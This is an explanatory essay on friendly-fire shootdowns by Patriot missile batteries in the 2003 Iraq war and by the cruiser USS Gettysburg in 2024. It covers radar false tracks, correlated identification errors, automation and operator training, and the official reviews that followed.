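According to the summary, "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", but it did not identify the procedures or who had violated them. The best evidence comes from a lawsuit that White's widow brought against Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer. Judge Richard Stearns set out Raytheon's arguments in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2008). Several of them cited an August 2003 letter in which the commander of US naval forces in the region criticised the battalion's tactical director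 for apparently not "amplifying" the radar data before firing, a step that the air commander's special instructions required.

Amplifying a track means calling up more detail about it. Riggs says the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The Patriot missiles launched before anyone checked. A training presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) allows a crew 10 to 60 seconds to verify a launch, check the expected impact point and identify the target. The crew at Echo seem to have had less time, or to have believed they did.

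Raytheon also argued, citing the letter, that the crews should have noticed the target's evasive turn and given a "hold fire" order, which makes missiles destroy themselves in flight. This was a much smaller chance to prevent the hit. White's father said in interviews that the missiles hit in less than ten seconds. The soldiers would have had to see the turn, understand it and give the order within that time.

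Raytheon had a reason to emphasise the soldiers' mistakes, but the naval commander had nothing to gain from defending Raytheon, and Riggs had separately reported that the crew did not check the speed. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

According to Riggs's sources, the symbol for the squadron commander's jet also changed from "unknown" to a ballistic missile on the display of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, and the battery received orders to launch. Its officers, who were further to the rear and had more time, waited, checked the flight data and did not fire.

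UPI describes a simulation, presented in 1995, in which Patriot crews who waited 60 seconds before firing reduced fratricide by 86 percent without letting more hostile aircraft through. The simulated enemies were all aircraft, but a crew who believe a ballistic missile is about to land on them can't wait a minute, so any check has to be very quick or come before the emergency.

### Why the agreement added so little evidence

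White's case is a clearer example of correlated confirmation than the F-15 pilots' briefings in 1994, because two radars really did detect his jet.

Suppose a thousand friendly jets and one enemy missile fly past a battery. The battery always identifies the missile correctly but also classifies one jet in a hundred as a missile. It therefore reports eleven missiles, ten of which are jets, so each report has about a 9 percent chance of being right.

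Now a second battery checks those eleven objects. If its errors are independent of the first battery's, it will mislabel an average of 0.1 of the ten jets, since it mislabels one jet in a hundred. The chance that an object is a missile when both batteries report one then rises to about 91 percent. But if the cause of the first battery's errors usually affects the second as well, the second might mislabel eight of the ten jets. Both batteries would then report the same nine objects as missiles, and because only one of them is a missile, the chance would be 11 percent.

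These figures are invented, but they illustrate why it matters whether the batteries' errors are independent. If two batteries are each right about friendly jets 99 percent of the time, their agreement is almost conclusive evidence when their errors are independent, but can be hardly better than one battery's report when they tend to make the same errors. The display looks the same in both cases, so the crew cannot use it to tell them apart.

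The coordination centre's designation added even less evidence if it was based on the rear battery's report. The rear battery reported a missile, the centre labelled the track, the forward battery's report seemed to confirm the label, and the centre's confirmation then reassured the forward battery. An error can come to seem more credible in this way without anyone making a new observation.

Echo's crew had good reason to value a second battery's view. False missile tracks had been appearing on Patriot displays for weeks, and crews tried to identify them by checking with other batteries. They often had to use malfunctioning mobile phones, according to *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), which quotes Riggs's reporting. Checking with another battery works when an error affects only one radar, but it failed on 2 April because both batteries had made the same error.

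### What the batteries had in common

There is strong published evidence that the batteries influenced each other, but weaker evidence about why both misidentified the jet in the first place.

| What the batteries may have shared | Public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Each other's reports | Central Command found that the reports increased the operators' confidence | Strong |
| Classification software | Both used Patriot, but details of the software are secret | Probably shared; its part in the error is unproven |
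| Viewing conditions | Both tracked the same jet at about the same time; the Army found an "electromagnetic anomaly" affecting the battery | Partial |
| Expectations | Riggs heard briefings that predicted chemical missile attacks around Karbala | Good for Echo's battalion, unknown for others |

Both batteries displayed the same wrong label for the jet, although they tracked it from different places and therefore different angles. An unusual angle probably didn't cause the mistake. The cause may have been something that doesn't depend on angle, such as the software, or one battery may have passed its label to the other. The third error, at Alpha Battery, involved the other F/A-18, which makes a weakness shared by the batteries more likely.

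According to the naval commander's letter, an AWACS was correctly tracking White's jet as friendly. Its evidence was independent of the Patriot batteries' because an AWACS uses a different radar from a different position, and its controllers talk to the pilots they are tracking. One report from it would have been more useful than one from a third Patriot battery. As in 1994, the information did not reach the people who fired. The letter attributed this failure in 2003 to the military's decision not to integrate Patriot with the rest of the air-defence system.

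Early warning of missile launches should have given the crews another check. A U.S. Army paper from September 2003 listed a failure to receive ballistic missile early warning over Link 16. If a reliable warning network had detected no launch, the crews would have had a reason to doubt the symbol.

Raytheon, citing the letter, suggested that White might not have switched on his IFF transponder. UPI notes that the Navy generally required a Mode 4 check before each take-off from a carrier, and that White's squadron commander also had a transponder. A switched-off transponder would have removed one safeguard, but it would not explain why White's jet looked like a ballistic missile.

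### False missile tracks from neighbouring radars

Patriot batteries had been displaying false missile tracks since before the invasion. In Kuwait, Riggs watched soldiers at a battalion's operations centre focus on what appeared to be an incoming missile until a Raytheon employee burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. More often, the false tracks did not correspond to any real object. Officers said they had never seen such tracks before Kuwait, and Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them.

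An Army report cited by CBS News confirms that batteries at various places in the region saw these tracks. Patriot's computers usually corrected the mistake. But Riggs counted hundreds of false tracks before and during the invasion, while NBC News reports that 17 missiles were fired at Kuwait, so a missile symbol alone was wrong far more often than it was right.

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had criticised Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War, proposed an explanation in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, a set of slides dated April 2004. A radar measures the distance to an aircraft by sending out a pulse, timing the echo, multiplying the time by the speed of light and halving the result. According to Postol, if another Patriot radar nearby is using the same operating mode, its pulse can also bounce off the aircraft and reach the first radar.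 The first radar then treats this pulse as a late echo of its own and calculates a second object, farther away in the same direction.

In Postol's example, a delay of a tenth of a millisecond adds 15 kilometres to the aircraft's apparent distance from the radar. Because the radar is looking upwards, the false object, or ghost, also appears higher than the aircraft. For example, a jet might fly level at an altitude of 9 kilometres, moving directly away from the radar at 250 metres a second and starting 10 kilometres from it along the ground. If the delay stays constant, the jet's ghost first appears about 19 kilometres up. Over the next 25 seconds, the ghost sinks to about 16 kilometres and seems to move almost 40 percent faster than the jet. Postol's slides show that for certain altitudes and distances between radars, a ghost's path can closely match that of a short-range Iraqi missile.

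The explanation fits the setting well, because the coalition had 54 Patriot batteries in eight countries, and many of those in Kuwait and Iraq were close together. It also explains why the problem was new to crews who had trained with fewer radars around them, and it is compatible with the Army's conclusion about an "electromagnetic anomaly". According to the Arms Control Association, an Army report also suggested that interference between electronic signals could have contributed to Patriot's mistaken interception of an American fighter.

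The ghost explanation fits White's death less well. A Patriot missile fired at a ghost 15 kilometres beyond a jet should miss the jet, but these missiles hit it. For the explanation to work, the system must also have confused the ghost with the real aircraft. MIT Technology Review includes this step in its summary of Postol's idea, in which the system might have correlated false targets with actual aircraft nearby. The Army's later software changes included better correlation, but its announcement did not connect the changes to ghosts.

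The track's direction is also a difficulty. With a constant delay, a ghost descends only if the aircraft is flying away from the radar, and climbs if it is approaching. Echo's display predicted an impact on Echo itself, so either the delay would have had to change as the jet moved, or the track would have had to come from another battery. Either is possible, since the delay depends on the positions of both radars and the jet, but Postol had to estimate the batteries' positions from an Army briefing slide.

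Riggs's own sources said that the symbol on Echo's display did not resemble any false track they had seen before. The jet's track may have been a different kind of error, or a false track may simply have merged with a real aircraft and so looked more solid than usual.

Patriot could have misclassified White's jet without a ghost, by detecting it where it really was and giving it the wrong label, as the British Board concluded had happened to the Tornado. CBS News reports that Patriot crews with simulated missiles had friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, and in one of them would have destroyed four F-16s. The Arizona Daily Star quotes a Raytheon executive, who was an Army officer at the time, as saying that the Army knew before 2 April that Patriot had misidentified friendly vehicles as enemy targets. These reports are evidence of a general weakness in identification,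 but they do not show why a jet near Karbala matched a ballistic missile, which is much faster and normally follows a very different path.

Alpha Battery's experience slightly favours misclassification over a ghost. Its officers held fire after looking at the flight data, which suggests that the data looked like an aircraft's even though the track had a missile symbol. A ghost would more likely have produced misleading speed and height as well. But Riggs does not report the figures, and Alpha was tracking the other jet.

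Whatever the cause, commanders could have warned the crews. A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but an Army report quoted by Riggs found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The pilots did not hear of it either. The day after White's death, Echo's display showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the coordination centre and had authority to fire, but their officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed the fifteen tracks were friendly aircraft.

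### Evidence that is secret or missing

The lawsuit might have tested these explanations, but in September 2008 the Secretary of the Army claimed the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The claim covered the software that tells aircraft from missiles, the design and weaknesses of Patriot's IFF, and the rules of engagement and orders given to the battery. These facts are needed to tell whether the cause was a ghost, a classification error or a mistake by the crew.

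Stearns accepted that White's family could make an initial case from public information. But he decided that Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing secrets, so he dismissed the suit in December 2008. As a result, nobody challenged the Army's finding of an "electromagnetic anomaly" in court, and the public evidence does not show what the anomaly was.

Opening the files might still not resolve the question because, according to Riggs, none of the electronic data recorders in Echo's battalion were working on the night of the shootdown. Soldiers had often complained that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce.

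## What the reviews of Patriot found and what was changed

White's family could not use the secret evidence in court, but two official reviews had access to some of it and published their main conclusions. From August 2003 to June 2004, a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. Its full report is classified, but it released a summary. In 2004 the general commanding Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defence, asked the Army Research Laboratory for a separate study of how the crews had worked with the system.

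### Three shortfalls

The task force said the data were often insufficient to determine exactly what had failed in the three incidents of 2003, so it listed three broader shortfalls instead.

Mode IV, the encrypted form of IFF, had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it properly. The summary does not explain what was wrong with it. According to an Army briefing on lessons from the war, which Government Executive described in July 2003, requests for identification had overloaded aircraft transponders in earlier tests and exercises. This partly explains the poor performance. A bench test with one interrogator and one transponder would not reveal the fault, because it appears only when many interrogators are working in the same airspace.

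The task force also found that Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis did not share and match their tracks the way people tended to assume they did. The communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there". A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with its battalion headquarters as its closest connection. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon operational testing, had already reported in 1995 that the services used different message formats, terminology and methods of matching tracks.

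Finally, Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the crews engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

No single programme was responsible for Mode IV or for the links between systems. In *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), MIT Technology Review asked Raytheon about the shootdowns, and a spokesman replied that combat identification and situational awareness "transcend just the Patriot" and that only the Army could discuss the repairs. Raytheon could not have solved these problems alone, which may be one reason they had lasted so long.

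### How a one-in-a-million error becomes likely

The task force pointed out that even a very rare failure could lead to friendly fire, because Patriot units had so many chances to fail. It counted up to 40 American and 22 allied fire units, which it rounded to 60. If each unit had seen each of the 41,000 coalition flights once, there would have been 2.46 million sightings. Most flights were out of range of most units, but a unit that can see an aircraft may reassess its label many times, so a total in the millions is reasonable.

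The table shows the results expected from 2.46 million sightings if Patriot mislabeled friendly aircraft as missiles at a fixed rate and each sighting were independent of the others.

| Assumed error rate per sighting | Expected false missile labels | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 25 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 91 percent |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 22 percent |
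| 1 in 100 million | 0.025 | 2 percent |

At an error rate of one in a million, crews would see nine real missiles and two or three false ones, so about a fifth of the missile labels would be wrong. Testing could hardly rule this out in advance, because testers would need about three million independent sightings without an error to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million.

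The real error rate is secret, but it was probably higher than one in a million, since Riggs counted hundreds of false tracks. Errors are also not independent, because a jet with a broken transponder may look like a missile to every battery it passes. However, a false label leads to a launch only if nobody catches it.

The two shootdowns were rare relative to the number of sorties, at about one for every 20,000, but frequent relative to the number of Patriot engagements. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18 percent) against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives 25 percent, or three in 12, because it includes the F-16's attack on a Patriot radar, in which Patriot did not fire.

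The 18 percent also depends on how many missiles the enemy fired. If Iraq had fired ninety and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up about 2 percent of engagements, but the danger to each pilot would have been the same.

### How operators became supervisors

The Army Research Laboratory's study began when Michael Vane, the general at Fort Bliss, emailed to ask how to establish vigilance at the right time in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, led the study. In the summer and autumn of 2004, his team read the investigators' reports, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train. They traced the operators' behaviour to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

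Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if an operator authorises it, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls an engineer telling him that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where missiles share the sky with aircraft and are easier to confuse with them. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

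As the Army added automation over the next two decades, the operators' job shrank to supervisory control, which meant watching the computer work and stepping in if something went wrong. This is hard because a supervisor has to stay alert through long quiet periods, notice a mistake within seconds and understand the software well enough to correct it. Patriot's automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

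The designers left operators to handle whatever the computer could not, but paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and nobody included it in training or procedures. The designers therefore relied on operators to catch classification errors, while the Army taught them to trust the system without question.

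Training also gave crews no practice in judgement. They rehearsed air battles much as they rehearsed setting up their equipment, by repeating a routine until they could do it well. The Army's investigators called these "rote drills". The Army assessed crews on the same drills, so the crews and their commanders believed the crews were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the battery's control van and at the battalion's coordination centre. According to the Army briefing in Government Executive, officers had trained for 12 years to focus on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

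Hawley's team recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers, not the computer, made the final decision to fire, and that it train crews to a much higher level of expertise. The Defense Science Board's full report reached similar conclusions, and an unclassified extract recommends training with confusing scenarios that contain "unbriefed surprises".

The agreement between the two reviews adds less support than agreement between independent reviews would, because they shared much of their evidence. The laboratory's team read the Army investigators' reports, and the task force heard briefings from the same investigations. The laboratory also reasoned back from the shootdowns to their causes and ran no experiment to measure how much the crews trusted the computer.

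In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned of the dangers of running Patriot automatically. By his account, an investigator who read it after the Iraq war said it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot there. Hawley says his field can predict the kinds of errors that will occur, but not when or how many. He also criticises his own profession, because MANPRINT, the Army programme meant to fit equipment to its users, had assessed Patriot for about twenty years without raising either of the problems his team found.

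*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators probably would not have helped much, because the operators had little time or information with which to overrule the computer. It blames a development process in which soldiers could not test a design until it was too late to change. Hawley also blames this process but puts more weight on operators' expertise. The crew at Alpha Battery, who checked the flight data on 2 April 2003 and held fire, are evidence for his view, although they had more time than the crew who shot White down.

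### The case for automatic fire

Patriot performed its assigned mission, engaging all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending. The task force counted eight engagements as successes, because enough other sensors had observed the results, and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight, which made them easier targets. But their range was short, and crews had to hit them at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons.

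When many missiles arrive together in a saturation attack, people who have to approve each shot might not keep up. Hawley therefore supports automatic operation for such attacks, and warns that a crew who trust the machine too little can also fail. In his 2007 report, he estimated that the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide in the Tornado case, while the British Board estimated about a minute.

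The right setting for automatic fire depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the air. In Iraq in 2003, coalition aircraft flew about 4,600 sorties for every missile engagement, so there was a strong case for slower, more careful decisions. But limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would not have saved White, because Patriot had classified his jet as a ballistic missile.

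### False targets in the 1991 war

Twelve years earlier, in the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot units had already fired at targets that did not exist. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, part of a review of the war, counts 20 false detections. They began on 18 January, two days before the first real missile attack on that theatre of the war. Patriot units fired 22 or 24 missiles at these false targets, depending on the report.

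Stray signals from nearby AWACS aircraft, jamming pods on fighters, test equipment, airport radars and communications systems caused the false targets. None of this equipment had to be faulty. Its signals could enter through the back of the Patriot radar, and software flaws caused the computer to treat them as targets.

An Army document recorded that Patriot had intercepted a Scud, an Iraqi ballistic missile, near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia on 18 January, and a battery received credit for the first successful interception. Iraq had fired no missile at Dhahran that day, so Patriot had launched at nothing. The mistake was not identified in most records until after the war, so crews and commanders at the time would have had more reason to trust the system.

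In the first days of the war, Patriot fired automatically. Units then switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire. Technicians also changed the software and fitted makeshift shrouds to the backs of the radars. The Department of Defense found no evidence that Patriot units engaged false targets after 23 January. Manual control could have prevented launches but not the false detections themselves, so the shrouds and software changes probably also helped.

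Hawley says the Army came home from the war "very full of itself" about Patriot, grew complacent and came to rely on the automatic mode instead of keeping to manual control. The Army also overestimated Patriot's success. President George H. W. Bush told Raytheon's workers in 1991 that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but according to MIT Technology Review, a congressional investigation put the number at no more than four of 47.

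### New firing rules in 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. According to *Patriot Wars*, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but the battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

White died while this rule was in force. Hawley's account of the launch matches Riggs's, but Hawley adds that the battalion's tactical director intended only to prepare for an engagement. The director either did not know that readying the launchers would lead to automatic fire or forgot under pressure. The new rule had made readying the launchers the last step before firing, but the order to do so still sounded like an order to prepare.

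Hawley, like Postol, attributes the track to radar interference. He explains that a missile fired at a false target could still hit a real jet because this type of Patriot missile carries its own seeker. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and detected the F/A-18 instead.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from its controlling authority. This gave the decision to people who could see more of the airspace than a battery could. But a ballistic missile can hit before a battery gets permission, and Hawley thinks the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, and no Patriot unit fired again in that campaign, so the rule was never tested in the war. Similar restrictions were still in place when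 he wrote in 2017.

The Army's 2003 briefing recommended running the systems manually, keeping batteries from operating alone, and setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor can protect an aircraft even if its transponder is dead, provided that the pilot and every nearby battery have the same map.

### New software and the same training problems

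The Army developed the Post-Deployment Build 6 software package to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. It tested the software with a new Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, modelled on the combat information centre of a warship. If the idea worked, the larger team at the Center would make firing decisions instead of the few people in a battery's van.

Hawley's team watched soldiers prepare for the test in 2005 and 2006. The soldiers completed the scheduled training without reaching the required standard. During the test, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still far too common, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. Army evaluators concluded that the software required more skill than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley's team nonetheless came under heavy pressure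 to support releasing the software on the promise that it would be fixed later.

Part of the difficulty was administrative. When a test revealed a hardware or software fault, the programme manager had to produce a repair plan, and the evaluator monitored its progress. The evaluator could report poor training found in tests to the commands responsible but had no authority to make them respond.

DOT&E's *Patriot*, an assessment for fiscal year 2016, still listed better training as an unfinished recommendation. Tests of three successive software versions had found that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. By 2017, Hawley reports, trainees were practising situations like those of 2003 and learning to question the computer's labels, and the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong. But courses were not substantially longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before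 they became truly proficient.

The next version, Build 8, was meant to reduce false tracks and improve IFF. Ground tests in 2015 used mostly simulated targets, and the system did not always classify them correctly. It also interrogated aircraft too often, the kind of behaviour that had overloaded transponders before the 2003 war. The Army changed the software and planned to check the fix in the next round of tests.

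DOT&E also noted that the Army had postponed a flight test against an anti-radiation missile until 2021 because no suitable target was available. That would be 18 years after a Patriot crew mistook the Tornado for this kind of missile and shot it down. Simulation can partly make up for missing flight tests. DOT&E reported that in fiscal year 2023, testers fed simulated full-scale combat into live Patriot batteries, with simultaneous missile, cyber and electronic attacks. Such a test can reveal a tendency to fire on friendly aircraft only if the simulation includes many of them.

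### Mode 5 and the Link 16 fault

The Pentagon responded to the failures of Mode IV by replacing it. DOT&E reported in 2004 that the National Security Agency, which approves military codes, had withdrawn its certification of Mode IV, so every user would have to move to Mode 5.

One improvement in Mode 5 is that each transponder waits a random time before replying, so that replies from two aircraft flying close together do not overlap. This might have helped in 1994, because the accident board listed garbled replies as one possible reason the F-15s saw no lasting response from the Black Hawks.

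In 2006, seven years before the 2013 exercise, the test office, DOT&E, warned that developing Mode 5 equipment separately created a "significant risk" that some of it would not work together and would fail to prevent fratricide. In 2009 it reported that tests had produced false targets and tracks that swapped identities. Swapped identities are particularly dangerous because an enemy can be labeled as a friend and the friend can lose that label.

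The 2013 exercise showed that some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over Link 16 because they lacked the latest rules for formatting Link 16 messages, Military Standard 6016E. DOT&E reported in 2014 that the services were installing new software to correct this and expected the upgrades to take several years.

Later documents do not show whether the repair succeeded. According to the 2016 assessment, Patriot worked with Link 16 in some tests, but a problem starting the network prevented a demonstration in another. The assessment does not state whether a Mode 5 identification crossed the link. A 2019 U.S. Air Force budget document shows continuing work on a later version of the Link 16 message standard. The services may well have corrected the fault by now, but convincing evidence would be a joint test in which one service's system identifies a friend and another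 service's system displays the result.

Withington, a defence journalist, reported that NATO would keep using Mode 4 for some time after the June 2020 deadline for converting to Mode 5, because allied forces would convert at different speeds. During such a transition, an aircraft that does not answer in Mode 5 may be a friendly one with older equipment, so an interrogator needs to try both modes.

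### Networked air defence

In 2005 the Defense Science Board expected that by about 2015 Patriot would merge into MEADS, an American and European system with better connections to other air defences. In 2016 the Army was still upgrading Patriot and had begun to connect it to the Integrated Battle Command System, a network that lets different types of radars and launchers work together.

The network can give a battery information from sensors other than its own radar, which the crews of 2003 lacked. In a November 2015 test, Patriot destroyed a low-flying cruise missile target using tracking data from a distant Sentinel radar. In *Northrop's battle command system for Poland primes production pump*, Judson (2023) reported that the manufacturer was delivering equipment to Poland and preparing for full-rate production for the US Army.

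A shared air picture can also spread mistakes, as reports passed between crews did in White's case. If every battery gets its labels from one network, a single misclassification could reach all of them at once. Crews would need to see which sensor produced a label and whether independent evidence supported it.

Who may change a label or order a launch depends on doctrine and organisation as well as technology. Behrens, a career Army air-defence officer, writes that the services struggle to make their doctrine, organisations and equipment fit together. In 2026 Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* reported that Army air defenders were in the largest air and missile defence fight in American history, and that the Army was rethinking its strategy because of what it was learning.

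## USS Gettysburg in 2024 and the American jets lost in the 2026 war with Iran

US Navy warships already share radar data much as the Army hopes its missile batteries will, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg should have been among the best equipped. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, written days after the shootdown, describes the ship as the first of its class to go through a deep modernisation, which included significant upgrades to its air-defence equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser was directing air defence in the Red Sea for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Three days after the ship arrived, its crew mistook two of the carrier's F/A-18F Super Hornets for cruise missiles and fired at both. The two men in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit, and the second jet landed safely.

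The Navy published a 152-page investigation a year later. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw it. The Navy released it with three other reports on the Truman's mishaps, and it was the most heavily redacted of the four, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*.

### The hours before the shooting

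The carrier had been in the Red Sea for about a week, facing the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Marine Corps Times (2025), which gives the fullest timeline, reports that the Houthis had tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times since October 2023.

On the evening of 21 December the carrier launched its first strike on Houthi targets. Gettysburg's crew had not helped plan it, although they would have to distinguish the returning jets from missiles. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air-defence briefing for the night, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it and some units never received it.

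The strike began at about 17:00 GMT. Link 16 failed an hour later and stayed down until just after 21:00. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Americans had expected, so commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending against drones and missiles. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors with concerns. He had some reason to worry, because a crew that knows which jets are in the air and when they are due back can recognise many of them without an electronic reply, and the new orders presumably made the old schedule useless.

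As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people aboard Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the carrier and Gettysburg gave the aircrews conflicting information. During the jets' return, a new team took over in Gettysburg's combat information centre, where the crew run the ship's air defence.

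### Faults in the equipment, and who knew about them

The crew had several ways to recognise a Super Hornet, but all of them were working poorly that night or had been shortly before.

| Equipment | What it should have given the crew | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Coded replies from the jets' transponders | Intermittent failures, including out-of-date replies and missing Mode 5 replies |
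| Link 16 | Each jet's own report of its position and identity | Repeated losses in the preceding days, a three-hour outage that evening, and a fault affecting the self-reports |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) | Radar and IFF measurements from other ships and aircraft | IFF replies did not match up with CEC's tracks |
| SPY-1, the ship's main radar | Tracks of everything around the ship | Reduced coverage, until shortly before the firing, while a helicopter landed on the ship |
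| E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft | A view from above | Problems with its radar |

According to DOT&E, CEC combines raw measurements from every connected ship and aircraft into tracks that the ship's own combat system can use to aim. This goes further than a data link that passes finished tracks from one unit to another. The Navy's test force had not operationally tested CEC as integrated on Aegis ships such as Gettysburg, and expected to complete a test in fiscal year 2026.

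The IFF and CEC faults overlapped. If the ship's computers could not match IFF replies to CEC's tracks, a jet could have replied correctly and still appeared without a friendly label. Investigators also mentioned a display that failed to show Mode 5 replies. The published findings do not show which of these faults was active when the two jets approached.

A fault in one jet's transponder can't explain the mistake, because the ship's crew misidentified at least two jets within about a minute. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the Navy did not recover the wreck, so nobody could examine its transponder. But the second jet, whose crew had nearly died in the same way, returned. The common factors were the ship and the network that connected it to everyone else.

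It is harder to establish who knew about the faults. Several crew members told investigators that the IFF had failed often, but the people on duty when the missiles were fired did not know that it was malfunctioning. According to The Washington Times (2025), they were the new team, and the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Neither the IFF faults nor the Link 16 faults had been properly reported up the chain of command. Marine Corps Times writes that the strike group had left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed, which suggests that some reports did reach its staff.

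A fault on the ship also changes what a missing reply means. Suppose ten friendly jets and one missile are flying towards the ship, and one jet in twenty doesn't reply because its transponder is broken. On average, 0.5 jets are silent, so a silent contact is the missile two times in three. If the ship cannot display any replies, all ten jets look silent, and a silent contact is the missile only one time in eleven. Operators who don't know about the fault will still act as if the chance were two in three. If they also think all ten jets have landed, they will take any silent contact for an enemy.

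Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial commentary published before the report's release, goes further than the investigation. It states that CEC was not working at all that night, that the crew knew and failed to report it, and that a working CEC would have removed any chance of friendly fire. Part of this is plausible, since the investigation lists a deficiency in what is probably CEC (TWZ's quotation has "CDEC"). The last claim is too strong, because the Washington Times reports that the operators already had "multiple data points" indicating that the jets were friendly and still treated them as unknown.

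### From "unknown" to a missile launch

Gettysburg's crew first tagged the two jets "unknown" and then identified them as Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The published findings are vague about why the label changed. A jet approaching a carrier descends towards the ships, as does an attacking missile, and this similarity may have been enough to mislead a crew who had spent hours defending against real missiles. The reduced radar coverage could also have left the operators little time to track the jets before they were close.

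The ship fired the first missile at about 23:25 GMT on 21 December (22 December in the Red Sea). The target was a Super Hornet that had been refuelling other aircraft. The pilot and the weapon systems officer watched the launch and assumed the ship was firing at a drone they had also been looking for. Then the missile reached the top of its climb and turned towards them. They ejected, and the pilot heard the warhead explode after his parachute had opened.

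The strike group's staff learned that something was wrong at 23:25, when their military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly forces, on an object that someone had reported as a hostile cruise missile. A voice on the radio then called, "Stop shooting at us." The blue tracks mean that a friendly identification had reached at least one display in the group, but it isn't clear how long it had been there or whether anyone could have seen it before the launch.

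About a minute after the first launch, Gettysburg fired at the second Super Hornet, which had recently taken fuel from the first. The second jet's crew had just seen the explosion. The pilot switched on the afterburners to outrun the missile, told his weapon systems officer that they might have to eject, and decided to wait one more second. They saw the missile's motor burn out. It passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, close enough to shake the jet, and exploded in the sea.

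Accounts differ on whether speed alone saved the second crew. The Washington Times says that the missile "deactivated before impact". The Maritime Executive, citing a source who spoke to Fox News soon after the incident, reported that the Navy was investigating whether the missile's guidance had been shut off. If so, someone aboard Gettysburg may have realised the mistake in time. But what the crew described could also have happened without a shutdown, because a missile without power loses speed as it turns. Investigators concluded that the first crew were right to eject and that the second would have been justified in doing the same.

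Gettysburg's operators had also targeted a third friendly aircraft, according to Business Insider, but did not fire at it.

Several people tried to stop the shooting, but TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard and that people were confused about what the cruiser was firing at. The battle watch captain, the officer running the staff's watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. By then, an order could not have helped either jet, but it might have protected the third aircraft or any that followed.

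### What investigators blamed on equipment, training and command

The investigation cited the faults in IFF, Link 16 and CEC. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. This is evidence against the fault alone having caused the shootdown, because more than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the same long campaign. A fleet-wide problem also means another crew could have made Gettysburg's mistake.

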